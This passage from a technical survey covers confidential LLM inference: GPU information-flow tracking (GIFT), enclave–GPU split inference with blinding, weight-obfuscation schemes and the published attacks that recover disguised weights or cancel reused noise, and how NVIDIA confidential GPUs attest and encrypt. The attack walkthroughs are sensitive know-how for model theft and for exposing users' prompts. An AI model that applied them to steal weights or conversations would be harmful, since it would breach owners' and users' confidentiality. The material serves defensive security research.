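Timing could still defeat these checks. While one kernel reads Alice's KV cache, a background task might overwrite it with Bob's, and the monitor would label the result as Alice's. To prevent this, the monitor tracks which kernels last read and wrote each segment and makes conflicting kernels run one at a time.

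### Deriving the rules in advance

An earlier GPU tracking system added instructions to each kernel, which made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. Shi and colleagues instead analyse the unmodified kernels before the service starts. This is practical because a language model uses a limited set of kernels, which have few branches and usually come with source code.

A developer draws a graph of how data flows through the kernel and translates the kernel from CUDA into C++, partly with scripts. KLEE, which explores a program's possible paths using symbols in place of specific inputs, then checks that the graph includes every flow in the code. The resulting rule runs on the CPU. The monitor checks each kernel before launching it and can do this while the GPU is still running earlier kernels, so the checks rarely delay the GPU.

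The rule describes what the kernel should do, so it can miss a bug inside the kernel. In the activation bug, the kernel would read the wrong row even if the serving software passed correct arguments. Only the offline analysis could catch this, and only if it covered batches large enough to cause the overflow and the C++ translation overflowed in the same way. A rule could also miss the bug in the kernel that left part of its output unfilled. If that rule labelled the entire output as weights, the monitor would treat another user's leftover data as part of the model and allow it to mix with anyone's data.

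### The same design against the operator

Because plain GIFT trusts the operating system and hypervisor, an administrator could still read both Alice's text and Bob's.

GIFT-CC keeps the same encryption, rules and monitor, but runs the monitor in a confidential virtual machine attached to an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Users check by attestation that this protection is on before they send anything. The serving software runs outside the virtual machine, whereas in the usual confidential setup it would run inside.

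The trusted code in GIFT-CC includes the 5,600-line monitor, a cut-down Linux of about 1 million lines, NVIDIA's driver at 1.4 million, and the CUDA runtime, whose size is unknown. GIFT-CC no longer has to trust 3.6 million lines of vLLM and its libraries, or the host's own software. Shi and colleagues argue that NVIDIA's part is safe enough because nobody has reported a CUDA vulnerability in the past decade. That is weak evidence for code that outsiders mostly cannot read, especially since Honeycomb reports five security bugs in AMD's driver, found just by studying how it starts up.

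### What the two versions cost

The tests ran Qwen2.5 models on the serving program vLLM and the older OPT models on DistServe, a serving program that normally reads prompts on one GPU and writes replies on another. The workloads were ShareGPT (conversations with ChatGPT), HumanEval (programming tasks) and LongBench (summaries of long texts). Shi and colleagues tested GIFT on a machine with eight A800 GPUs, which have no confidential mode, and GIFT-CC on a single H100. They compared GIFT-CC both with an unprotected server and with the original server running entirely in confidential mode. The table gives the largest loss they found in each case.

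| Version and test | Loss against an unprotected server | Loss against the whole server in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT, request rate at equal latency | 5% | Not tested |
| GIFT, peak throughput | 4.1% (vLLM), 2.3% (DistServe) | Not tested |
| GIFT-CC, request rate at equal latency | 7% | 4% |
| GIFT-CC, peak throughput | 3.2% (vLLM), 6.7% (DistServe) | 1.7% (vLLM), 2.4% (DistServe) |
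| GIFT-CC, peak throughput with speculative decoding | 10.7% | 2.1% |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens at once and the large model checks them. The 10.7% loss comes mainly from confidential mode, which encrypts the traffic between CPU and GPU. A company that already runs its server in confidential mode would lose only about 2% more by adding GIFT's tracking. Plain GIFT does not protect against the operator, so its 5% figure is not comparable to the overhead of systems that do.

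Two optimizations keep this overhead low. When GPU memory runs short, the server moves part of the KV cache, which takes about 400 KB per token for OPT-13B, to the CPU's memory. Encrypting all the moved data cut throughput by 11% in one test, but keeping it unencrypted in the monitor's own memory reduced the loss to 1.9%. The monitor also keeps a copy of the KV block table, which raised throughput by 50% because each check no longer had to wait for the GPU to finish earlier kernels.

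The GIFT-CC results are more limited. With only one H100, Shi and colleagues could not test the 66- and 72-billion-parameter models, and they had to run both halves of DistServe on the same GPU. The tests also moved little of the KV cache out of GPU memory. A busier server would move more, and in confidential mode all of that traffic must be encrypted.

### What GIFT leaves out, and what changes would require

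Neither version defends against side channels or denial of service, and neither guarantees correct answers. Shi and colleagues assume that users will notice a badly degraded reply. But GIFT encrypts each token separately, so a compromised server could drop or reorder some of a user's own tokens, and the user might not notice a small change.

The rule library covers 29 kernel families, enough for models such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Each kernel with a new data-flow pattern needs another graph, translation and check by hand, but other models and serving programs can then reuse the rule. If the source code is unavailable, developers have to infer the rule by running the kernel on sample inputs, and it might miss a flow.

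Mixture-of-experts models may be harder to support. They send each token to one of several sets of weights, which the model chooses on the GPU. If a kernel reorders the rows according to that choice, the monitor cannot determine whose row went where without copying the result back, which would stall the GPU. Neither OPT nor Qwen2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model in the sizes tested.

GIFT needed fewer than 120 changed lines in each serving program, but only because those programs don't have to read the text. Some features do need to read it, such as stopping a reply at a chosen phrase, forcing the output into a fixed format, or screening prompts for abuse. Developers would have to move each of these into the monitor, adding to the code that everyone has to trust.

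Sharing saved prompts between users conflicts more directly with the design. Many services open every conversation with the same long instructions, and a server can save time by computing their KV cache once for all users. (Such reuse can also leak information through timing, as Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570* describes.) Under GIFT, the serving software cannot detect that two encrypted prompts begin with the same text, and each KV block belongs to one user. To share the common part, the monitor would need a way to label it as public and verify that it contains nothing private.

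## Splitting a model between a CPU enclave and an ordinary GPU

GIFT-CC can block the operator's access only on a GPU with a confidential mode. Split inference works without one because the CPU enclave disguises the data or the weights before an ordinary GPU multiplies them. If an attacker can't undo the disguise, nobody has to trust the GPU, its driver, its firmware or the PCIe link, and the cloud provider can install whichever card is fastest. Someone who taps the link or steals the card gets numbers that look random.

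Neural networks lend themselves to this split because their work comes in two kinds. Linear layers multiply the data by a matrix of weights, and between them come non-linear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, put the non-linear steps at about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier, so an enclave can handle those itself. The linear layers are too heavy for it. On the hardware of the time, an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than an enclave. But a linear layer is easy to disguise, because

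$$W(x + r) = Wx + Wr$$

In blinding, a party that knows $Wr$ for a random $r$ adds $r$ to the input, lets another party multiply the sum by $W$, and then subtracts $Wr$ from the result.

### Blinding the input

Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh built on this identity, does whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder on division by that prime after every sum or product. It first rounds the inputs and weights to whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. Secrecy depends on the remainders because every sum modulo a prime is equally likely whatever the input was, whereas a very large sum of ordinary numbers would hint at a large input.

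Take the prime 11, a layer with weights $W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$ and a user's input $x = (3, 4)$.

1. Before the query arrives, the enclave picks the random vector $r = (5, 9)$ and computes $Wr = (19, 32)$, which leaves $(8, 10)$.
2. When $x$ arrives, the enclave adds $r$ to get $(8, 13)$, which leaves $(8, 2)$. It sends this to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies by $W$ to get $(18, 14)$ and returns $(7, 3)$.
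4. The enclave subtracts $Wr$. The result is $(-1, -7)$, which is $(10, 4)$ modulo 11.

Multiplying directly gives $Wx = (10, 15)$, which is also $(10, 4)$ modulo 11. The enclave applies the non-linear step to this result, adds the next layer's random vector and repeats the exchange. The vector $(8, 2)$ gives the GPU no information about $x$, because each of the 121 possible inputs would produce it with exactly one choice of $r$, and the enclave picks every $r$ with the same probability.

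A hostile GPU could still return wrong answers. Slalom catches them with a check that Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a secret vector, say $s = (1, 2)$, and computes $sW = (4, 7)$ in advance. If $y = Wx$, then $s \cdot y$ must equal $sW \cdot x$ modulo 11. Here $s \cdot (10, 4) = 18$ and $(4, 7) \cdot (3, 4) = 40$, and both leave a remainder of 7. If the GPU had returned $(7, 4)$ instead of $(7, 3)$, the enclave would have computed $y = (10, 5)$. Then $s \cdot y = 20$, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the enclave would have rejected the answer.

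A wrong answer passes only if its error cancels against $s$, a one in 11 chance in this example. Slalom uses a prime of almost 17 million and checks each layer twice, so a cheating server has less than one chance in 22 billion of getting a wrong answer accepted anywhere in a 50-layer network. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the check takes 8,192 steps, compared with about 16.8 million for the multiplication. The enclave can store $sW$ in place of $W$, which cut the memory that VGG16 needed from 550 MB to 36 MB. It can also use the same $s$ for many queries, because $s$ never leaves the enclave.

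Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom with an Intel SGX enclave on a desktop processor and an NVIDIA Titan XP. With both blinding and checking on, VGG16 ran 10.7 times as fast as it did entirely inside the enclave, and a version of MobileNet, which does very little arithmetic per layer, ran 4.1 times as fast. With checking alone, the speedup reached 20.3 times. The baseline was slow because the enclave ran on a single CPU thread with 128 MB of protected memory, much less than VGG16's weights take up. An unprotected GPU would still have been several times faster than Slalom.

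### What blinding does not hide, and what it costs

The GPU needs $W$ in plaintext to multiply by it, so Slalom hides the input but not the weights. It therefore does not keep a company's model private on rented GPUs.

The enclave must also use a new $r$ for every query. If it blinded a second input, $(6, 4)$, with the same $r$, the GPU would receive $(0, 2)$. The operator could subtract this from the earlier $(8, 2)$ to get $(8, 0)$, the difference between the two inputs. This would reveal that the inputs share their second number and how far apart their first numbers are.

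Each new $r$ requires a new $Wr$, which takes the enclave as long to compute as $Wx$ would have. Blinding therefore moves the enclave's work to a time when nobody is waiting, without reducing the total. Slalom computes a stock of these values in advance and stores them, encrypted, outside the enclave. Tramèr and Boneh say this suits a service whose queries arrive at irregular intervals. Their speed-ups for private inference count only the time after the query arrives.

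A busy language model server has little idle time to build up such a stock. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured the preparation for LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. The enclave's CPU needed more than 70 milliseconds per layer for just one of the layer's weight matrices, or over 2 seconds per token across the model's 32 layers. They reported up to 32 seconds per token for a model with 405 billion parameters.

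Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones, causes a further problem because it multiplies two matrices that both come from the user's text. If the enclave blinds both, the product contains cross terms that depend on the user's data as well as the random numbers, so the enclave cannot compute them in advance. Attention accounts for about a quarter of the operations in a language model, but the image networks that Tramèr and Boneh tested do not use it.

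*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) hides the input with less computation but gives up the perfect secrecy of a one-time $r$. It treats a batch as a matrix $H$ with a row of numbers for each token. The enclave multiplies $H$ by a secret matrix $A$, so that each row the GPU receives is a blend of many tokens. Since $(AH)W = A(HW)$, the enclave can undo the blending with the inverse of $A$, without preparing $Wr$. It picks a new $A$ for every batch so that an attacker cannot combine what different batches reveal. A single batch may still leak information. If $A$ is a pure rotation, for instance, then $(AH)^\top(AH) = H^\top H$, and the operator can compute how the columns of the hidden data correlate. The paper analyzes such leaks and the conditions under which an attacker could undo the blending.

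### Keeping some layers in the enclave

Much of the research on hiding weights concerns not the cloud but models that a company puts on a customer's phone or in a car, where it fears the customer will copy them. The customer controls the device, including its GPU, but not the small enclave in its processor. Because a customer can always query the model and train an imitation on the answers, these defences aim only to ensure that having the device gives a thief no further advantage. Researchers compare an attack with two baselines, a black-box thief who can only send queries and a white-box thief who has all the weights.

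The early designs kept a few layers in the enclave and handed the rest to the GPU. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, sorted ten of them into five groups and attacked one from each:

- DarkneTZ keeps the last layer in the enclave.
- Serdab keeps the first four layers.
- Magnitude keeps the largest 1% of the weights.
- SOTER keeps a random fifth of the layers and multiplies the others by a secret number.
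- ShadowNet keeps the non-linear steps and disguises the linear layers.

The attacker in these tests could download public models, work out the protected model's architecture, and query it with a set smaller than 1% of its training data. The stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made with only black-box access. With no protection they were 4.24 times as accurate, so the defences did little to prevent theft. Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out whether a particular record had been in the training data. These attacks did 1.16 to 1.28 times as well as the black-box version, compared with 1.36 times with no protection.

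Putting more of the model in the enclave reduces the leak, but the right amount differed across models and datasets, so an owner would have to find it by experiment each time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the owner training the whole model on private data before dividing it, by which time the private information has spread through all the weights. *SecureInfer* (2025) argues that a designer can guess which layers of an image network matter most because the network processes an image in stages, while a language model spreads what it has learned across layers, attention heads and token positions.

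Zhang and colleagues' remedy, TEESlice, divides the model before training it. The GPU runs a publicly available model. The owner attaches small private slices to it, trains only those slices on the private data, and prunes them as far as possible without losing accuracy. Every weight trained on private data stays in the enclave. Attackers did no better than if the whole model had been in the enclave, and the enclave did less than a tenth of the computation that earlier designs required.

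No later attack described here breaks TEESlice, because the part it exposes contains nothing secret. However, TEESlice protects only what an owner adds to a public model, and a company that trained its model from scratch has no public part to give to the GPU. The owner must also train the model in this divided form, because TEESlice cannot divide a finished one.

In language models, the natural counterpart to the slices is LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that a company trains on its own data while leaving the original model unchanged. According to *AegisGuard*, keeping all the adapters in an enclave is safe but slow because data constantly moves between the enclave and the rest of the machine. AegisGuard therefore moves the less sensitive adapters to the GPU, which again requires judging which weights are sensitive, a judgement Zhang and colleagues found unreliable.

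### Disguising all the weights

Weight obfuscation gives the GPU a disguised version of every weight matrix. Take the weights from the earlier example, now in ordinary arithmetic, as a matrix with columns $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. The owner multiplies the first column by 5 and the second by 3, then swaps them, so the GPU holds the columns $(3, 9)$ and $(10, 5)$. For the input $(3, 4)$, the GPU returns $(45, 50)$. The enclave swaps these back and divides by 5 and 3 to get the correct product, $(10, 15)$. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, the enclave does 4,096 divisions and the GPU does the 16.8 million multiplications. The input needs separate protection, and these schemes generally use blinding for that.

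A stronger disguise would add a matrix $R$ of fresh random numbers to the weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why nobody does this. The enclave would have to subtract $xR$ from the GPU's answer, and computing $xR$ takes as much work as computing $xW$, so using the GPU would save the enclave no work. The enclave cannot compute $xR$ in advance, because $x$ is the live data. A practical disguise therefore needs some structure that lets the enclave remove it with little computation.

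| Scheme | What it does to the weights | How the enclave corrects the result |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | Multiplies a layer by a secret number | Divides by that number |
| ShadowNet | Scales and reorders, and adds noise | Subtracts the effect of the noise, then restores scale and order |
| TransLinkGuard | Reorders the columns, differently in each layer | Restores the order |
| LoRO | Adds a mask built from a few vectors | Subtracts the effect of the mask |
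| ArrowCloak | Scales, adds multiples of one shared vector, and reorders | Subtracts the effect of that vector, then restores scale and order |

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) reported that SOTER had up to 72.6% lower latency than running the whole model in an enclave, with no loss of accuracy. SOTER also checks the GPU's results by hiding inputs with known answers among the real data and comparing the GPU's outputs for those inputs with the stored answers.

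Some defences disguise only the weights that matter most. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) cites NNSplitter, which alters 0.002% of a model's weights. The altered weights stand out from their neighbours, and a thief who finds them needs to retrain only those.

### Attacks on the direction of the weights

Scaling a column changes its length and reordering changes its position, but neither changes its direction. The disguised column $(10, 5)$ points the same way as the original $(2, 1)$. A thief can compare the disguised columns with those of a public model, because most companies start from one and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), which changes the columns' directions only slightly. Suppose the public model has the columns $(2.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 3.1)$. The cosine of the angle between $(10, 5)$ and the first is 0.998, where 1 means the same direction, while the cosine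 with the second is only 0.68. The thief can therefore match the disguised column to the first public column.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned this into an attack, ArrowMatch, and tested it on five obfuscation schemes with BERT, GPT-2 and image models. The attacker controls the device, sees everything outside the enclave, has the public model the owner started from, and can label a small dataset by querying the protected model. The stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made with only black-box access, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection. The attack recovered the hidden order of the columns with more than 98% accuracy.

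Wang and colleagues then proposed ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column, changing the column's direction. The enclave needs little computation to remove the effect of a single vector. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than it would have with the whole model in the enclave, and inference was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model there. They also argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies.

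That argument does not hold. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, point out that such a proof must show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like a Learning with Errors problem. The rounding also introduces a factor that the equation omits, and the matrices are not random in the way the problem requires. In a preprint a month earlier, Chiang and colleagues had found a flaw in the same argument.

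ArrowCloak's proof fails, and the scheme can also be broken in practice because every column of the matrix contains a multiple of the same vector. An attacker can estimate this shared vector and remove it, after which the column directions match the public model again. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues did this using only the public model and the disguised weights, with no queries or training data. In six tests they recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden column positions, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

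One obvious fix is to use more than one secret vector. In tests on BERT, whose internal vectors are 768 numbers long, agreement between the copy and the original fell from 95.53% with 64 secret vectors to 48.05% with 512, although the attack still found 99.98% of the column positions. But removing 512 vectors from a layer of 768 by 768 weights takes the enclave about a third more multiplications than computing the layer itself, so the disguise stops saving the enclave work at about the point where it begins to be effective.

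### Attacks on reused noise

Saini and colleagues attacked the random noise instead of the weights. TransLinkGuard blinds some of the data before the GPU handles it, so $Wr$ again has to be prepared. With fresh noise every time, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to begin its reply to a 128-token prompt. A shortcut is to prepare about ten noise vectors at start-up, store $Wr$ for each, and mix them in new random proportions for every query. This reduced the delay to 3.61 seconds.

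The mixtures are all combinations of the same ten vectors, so they lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, even though they look random and each has 14,336 numbers in this model. An attacker who collects slightly more than ten samples can work out this subspace and cancel the noise completely.

This attacker controls everything outside the enclave, knows the protocol and the architecture, and can feed the enclave chosen values, but doesn't need a public version of the model. In simulations of the protocol, Saini and colleagues recovered the secret order of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about 6 minutes, and of one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model in about 101 minutes. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18. Storing more noise vectors only lengthened the attack in proportion to their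 number. Mixing random subsets of them forced the attacker to collect more samples, but the attack still succeeded every time.

Strictly, the attack breaks a fast version of TransLinkGuard that uses the shortcut. Saini and colleagues argue that the scheme would need the shortcut to be usable with large models, and their timings support that. SOTER openly uses the shortcut to test whether the GPU computes correctly. It makes its test inputs from ten stored ones, so an attacker can learn to tell them apart from real data, answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else. Slalom avoids both problems because it uses each $r$ only once and never sends the GPU the secret $s$ behind its check.

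### How far cheap disguises can go

Zhou and colleagues asked whether some better combination of the known tricks might still work. They found that seven published schemes, ArrowCloak and LoRO among them, use only four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, altering a few scattered weights, and adding a mask built from a few vectors. However an owner chains these together, the result reduces to one formula:

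$$\text{disguised } W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

Here $S$ is the scattered change, $L$ the mask, $D$ the scaling and $\Pi$ the reordering. Zhou and colleagues call this formula the security boundary of the four operations, since every combination of them that takes little compute is a special case of it. An attack that defeats the general formula therefore also defeats any new combination of this kind.

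Their attack, Collapse, defeats it. The attacker has the public starting model, a small amount of labelled data and several differently disguised copies of the same weights. Defenders change the secret keys every few rounds so that an attacker cannot accumulate observations under one key, but each change releases another disguised copy. Across four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, the stolen versions averaged 89.97% accuracy against the full formula, compared with 91.11% for an attacker with all the weights and 62.51% for one who could only send queries.

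The Collapse attack also defeated LoRO, raising the average accuracy of stolen copies to 90.63%. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) had reported that copies stolen from its protected models were 0.94 times as accurate as those stolen from a sealed, black-box model. Inference with LoRO took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for a model entirely inside the enclave.

Zhou and colleagues extend the formula with two new operations, which blend the columns and the rows so that no original column survives intact. On average, Collapse then did no better than black-box model theft. However, they tested the extended scheme only against the unmodified attack, and ArrowCloak had also withstood the attack its designers had in mind. They do not claim that the extended scheme is secure in general.

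The prototype of the new scheme is also slow. It took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT, and the GPU was computing for only about 5 of them, so a faster GPU would barely help. The rest of the time went to disguising data, moving it and correcting results. The prototype runs Python inside the enclave and passes data through sockets, so better engineering could save much of this time.

In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues similarly report that the schemes with real security guarantees are slow because they return to the enclave so often, and that the fast ones are insecure. They propose a scheme meant to be both fast and secure. It would be wise to wait until researchers have tried to attack it before trusting it with valuable weights.

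### From phones to rented GPUs

Most of these attacks assume that the person stealing the model owns the device, but a cloud operator is in much the same position. The operator sees everything outside the enclave, can record it for months, and can open a customer account to send queries. Shen and colleagues suggest that SOTER could also protect a model on a cloud server when the model's provider distrusts the server's owner. The attacks on SOTER would apply there too.

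ArrowMatch, Collapse and the attack on ArrowCloak all compare the disguised weights with a public model, so they would not work in the same way on a model that a company trained from scratch. This does not prove that such a model is safe. The attack on reused noise needs no public model, though the attacker must be able to feed the enclave chosen values. An operator who controls the GPU's replies could do that unless the enclave had a sound way to check them.

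Server enclaves also have far more memory than those in phones and desktop processors. Saini and colleagues note that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP can protect tens of gigabytes, enough for many models. The speed of the CPU limits these enclaves. Even on the server that Saini and colleagues tested, using fresh noise was 37 to 55 times slower than the shortcut.

The prompt also needs protection on a rented GPU, but not on a phone, where the suspected attacker typed it. TransLinkGuard's reordering is designed to cancel out inside the attention step, so the GPU computes the true keys and values. These make up the KV cache, from which Luo and colleagues recovered users' text when they also had the model's weights. On a rented GPU, a scheme like this would protect the weights for a time but expose the conversation to the operator.

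### What is left once GPUs have a confidential mode

When researchers began to split models, no GPUs had a confidential mode. Some now do, but papers on splitting mostly set them aside. Wang, Dong and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such GPUs were not widely available. Zhou and colleagues leave Hopper and Blackwell GPUs out of their scope. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that mature support was still largely confined to recent NVIDIA server chips. This limited support remains a good reason to split models on phones, cars and laptops, but a company that rents GPUs in a data centre can usually choose one with a confidential mode.

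In the cloud, the best remaining argument for splitting a model comes from mixed fleets. GELO considers a provider that has both H200 GPUs, which have a confidential mode, and cheaper L40S cards, on which its privacy rules forbid plaintext. Running everything on the H200s would limit the cluster's throughput. If the protected side can mix the hidden states before an L40S multiplies them, the cheaper cards become usable. The weights are not secret from the provider in such a cluster, so weight obfuscation's weak record does not matter.

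A smaller advantage of one-time blinding is that users need to trust only the CPU's protection, whereas users of a confidential GPU must trust the GPU's as well. With blinding, a flaw in the GPU's firmware or a key stolen from its maker would reveal nothing about the input. An operator who already holds the weights, and whose traffic leaves enough quiet hours to prepare the random numbers, could offer its users this stronger guarantee. A company that needs to hide its weights from the operator has no equivalent option, since every lightweight disguise covered here that faced a determined test has failed, and TEESlice protects only what the owner adds to a public model.

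## Trusted hardware: how a confidential GPU works

A confidential GPU hides both the weights and the prompts from the operator. Unlike blinding or weight obfuscation, it does not change the model's arithmetic, but the user has to trust the GPU and its maker.

In the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) argue that customers can keep their existing software because running a program on a confidential GPU is the same as running it on a regular one once the GPU has passed its checks. Confidential mode doesn't need Honeycomb's preconditions for each kernel or GIFT's flow rule. While the technology was still in development, Microsoft similarly called for hardware that encrypts traffic without the application having to do anything.

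Customers can also use attestation to check the machine before they send a prompt or release the key to their weights. NVIDIA tells end users that "no one, not even the system's builders, can look at their data". That promise depends on both the chip and the software running inside the protected zone.

### From Graviton to the H100

In 2018 Volos, Vaswani and Bruno proposed Graviton, a design that lets a GPU protect a program's data from the host by changing its command processor, the unit that receives commands from the driver. Outsiders can't alter an NVIDIA chip, so Graviton's designers could evaluate it only by emulation, as Gu and colleagues note.

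NVIDIA could change the chip, and its GPUs already kept decrypted films in a protected area of memory whose contents only the display hardware could output. NVIDIA adapted this idea for the A100, and Microsoft offered the result, Ampere Protected Memory, as a private preview on Azure. It kept data secret, but a hostile host could still read the code and tamper with both the code and the data.

The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first NVIDIA GPU with a full confidential mode. NVIDIA opened the mode to early users in July 2023 and to everyone in February 2024. Blackwell, the next generation, also has it.

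### A session from power-on to the first prompt

Suppose a company wants to serve its own model on a rented H100. The cloud operator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the card, which takes effect when the GPU resets. The operator can safely control this setting because the company will later check that confidential mode is on.

As the GPU starts, a chain of small security processors boots. Each piece of firmware must carry NVIDIA's signature to run. The GPU also measures what it loads by storing hashes of the firmware and important settings. The GPU's root of trust is a private key, unique to the chip, that NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacturing. NVIDIA says this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines its fused secret with the firmware measurements to derive another key, which signs its attestation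 reports, so the signing key depends on which firmware booted.

The GPU then blocks most access from the host. On an ordinary GPU, an administrator can use the PCIe link to read device memory and the control registers, the small storage cells that hold the chip's settings. Gu and colleagues tried to read the H100's whole register space, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 reads (0.02%) did, and almost all the others returned zero. The host needs a few registers to manage the card, but NVIDIA does not publish what each of these 1,042 registers does.

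Next, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine has to agree on a secret with the GPU, even though the untrusted host relays every message. They use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, with a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In a toy version, both sides openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23:

1. The driver picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of $5^6$ divided by 23, which is 8.
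2. The GPU picks 15 and sends the remainder of $5^{15}$, which is 19.
3. The driver computes $19^6$ and the GPU computes $8^{15}$. Both leave the remainder 2, which is their shared secret.

The host has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but not 6 or 15. With numbers this small it could find the two it hasn't seen by trial, but real exchanges use numbers far too large for that. The host could also pose as the GPU and run the exchange itself, so the GPU has to prove its identity with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA.

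The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Thirty-two of them protect the copy engines, which move data into and out of the GPU. Each engine has separate keys for each direction, and for applications and the driver.

The next step is attestation. A verifier, which can run inside the virtual machine or as a remote service, obtains the GPU's certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one. It checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the 64 measurement records in the GPU's signed report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver release.

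The CPU supplies a separate report on the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's remote service can check it together with the GPU's report. Both checks are needed because the virtual machine holds the prompts and weights in plaintext before the GPU gets them, and because the GPU might not be in confidential mode.

Once the evidence passes verification, the model owner's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA says this check normally happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual requests.

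The weights and prompts reach the GPU through a bounce buffer, the same kind of shared buffer that a confidential virtual machine uses for its network card. The virtual machine encrypts them with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches a tag for detecting changes. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks the tag and decrypts the data into the GPU's protected memory. Replies return the same way.

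Each end also counts the messages and uses the count in the encryption. If the host records message 7 and replays it when the GPU is due to receive message 8, the tag does not match and the GPU rejects it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a faster method for Blackwell, in which the CPU and GPU encrypt the PCIe link directly, without a bounce buffer. This method requires a compatible CPU.

The host must not be able to change the GPU's commands either, since it could then make the GPU run a different kernel. Gu and colleagues traced how the driver sends commands for moving memory. A security processor first verifies a small set of signed starter commands. These fetch longer, encrypted command lists, decrypt them inside protected memory and run them.

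A processing core that works on protected data cannot access memory outside the protected region, and any attempt causes a fault. So even a faulty or malicious kernel can't write a user's text to the host's memory, and data can leave only through engines that encrypt it. Honeycomb's validator tries to prove something similar about each kernel in advance, whereas here the hardware enforces it as the kernel runs.

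Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. Hopper offers a mode that gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that join them. This mode encrypts the PCIe traffic, but NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. The mode also cannot replace its encryption keys during a session, so a customer who wants new ones has to restart the virtual machine.

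Blackwell encrypts NVLink too. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) still limited a Blackwell confidential virtual machine to one GPU, but by 2026 it supported up to eight, with encrypted links between them. When a session ends, a reset destroys the keys and wipes the GPU before the next customer gets it.

### How unchanged the code really is

The release notes list dozens of CUDA functions that fail in confidential mode. Some let the GPU read a program's ordinary CPU memory directly, which a confidential virtual machine forbids. Others share memory with graphics software, which matters little for language models. Confidential mode also lacks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card copy data to and from a GPU without going through the CPU. Its absence matters more to companies that spread one model over several servers or move KV caches between them.

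Most programs will still run, but they may need changes to run fast. For its benchmark on Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA modified the serving program SGLang and FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels. FlashInfer times several kernels to find the fastest, and it needed a different timer in confidential mode. SGLang had to move some copying off its main path because, in this mode, copies that normally run in the background can block the program. With these changes, the largest loss of throughput was 7.5%.

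### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell B200 use firewalls to block access to protected memory, but they store data there as plaintext. Like Honeycomb, this design relies on how hard it is to probe memory inside the chip's package.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is an exception. It has external memory chips, and the GPU encrypts its traffic with them, according to NVIDIA's release notes. This may explain why descriptions of confidential GPUs disagree about whether the memory is encrypted. The encryption also addresses a weakness in Honeycomb's test card, whose memory chips Honeycomb left unencrypted.

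### Can tenants divide one confidential GPU?

NVIDIA has given contradictory accounts of whether virtual machines can share a confidential GPU. On its page about Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), it advertises up to seven instances on Hopper and Blackwell, each isolated with confidential computing. But the white paper describes only pass-through, in which a whole GPU goes to one virtual machine, and a footnote adds that virtual machines do not share GPUs.

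In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user found that MIG could be enabled on the GPU only when confidential mode was off. The reply was "Regardless of advertising, MIG + CC is not currently supported." In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user points out that NVIDIA's first white paper included a case with several tenants per GPU and that the newer one dropped it. NVIDIA evidently designed for this kind of sharing, since it has filed a patent application for it. According to the technical documents, which are a safer guide than the advertising, each confidential GPU is assigned whole to one virtual machine. MPS does not work in confidential mode either.

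The rules for grouping GPUs also vary. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, lists Blackwell groups of one, two, four or eight. But NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software require a virtual machine that uses several GPUs to take every GPU in the server.

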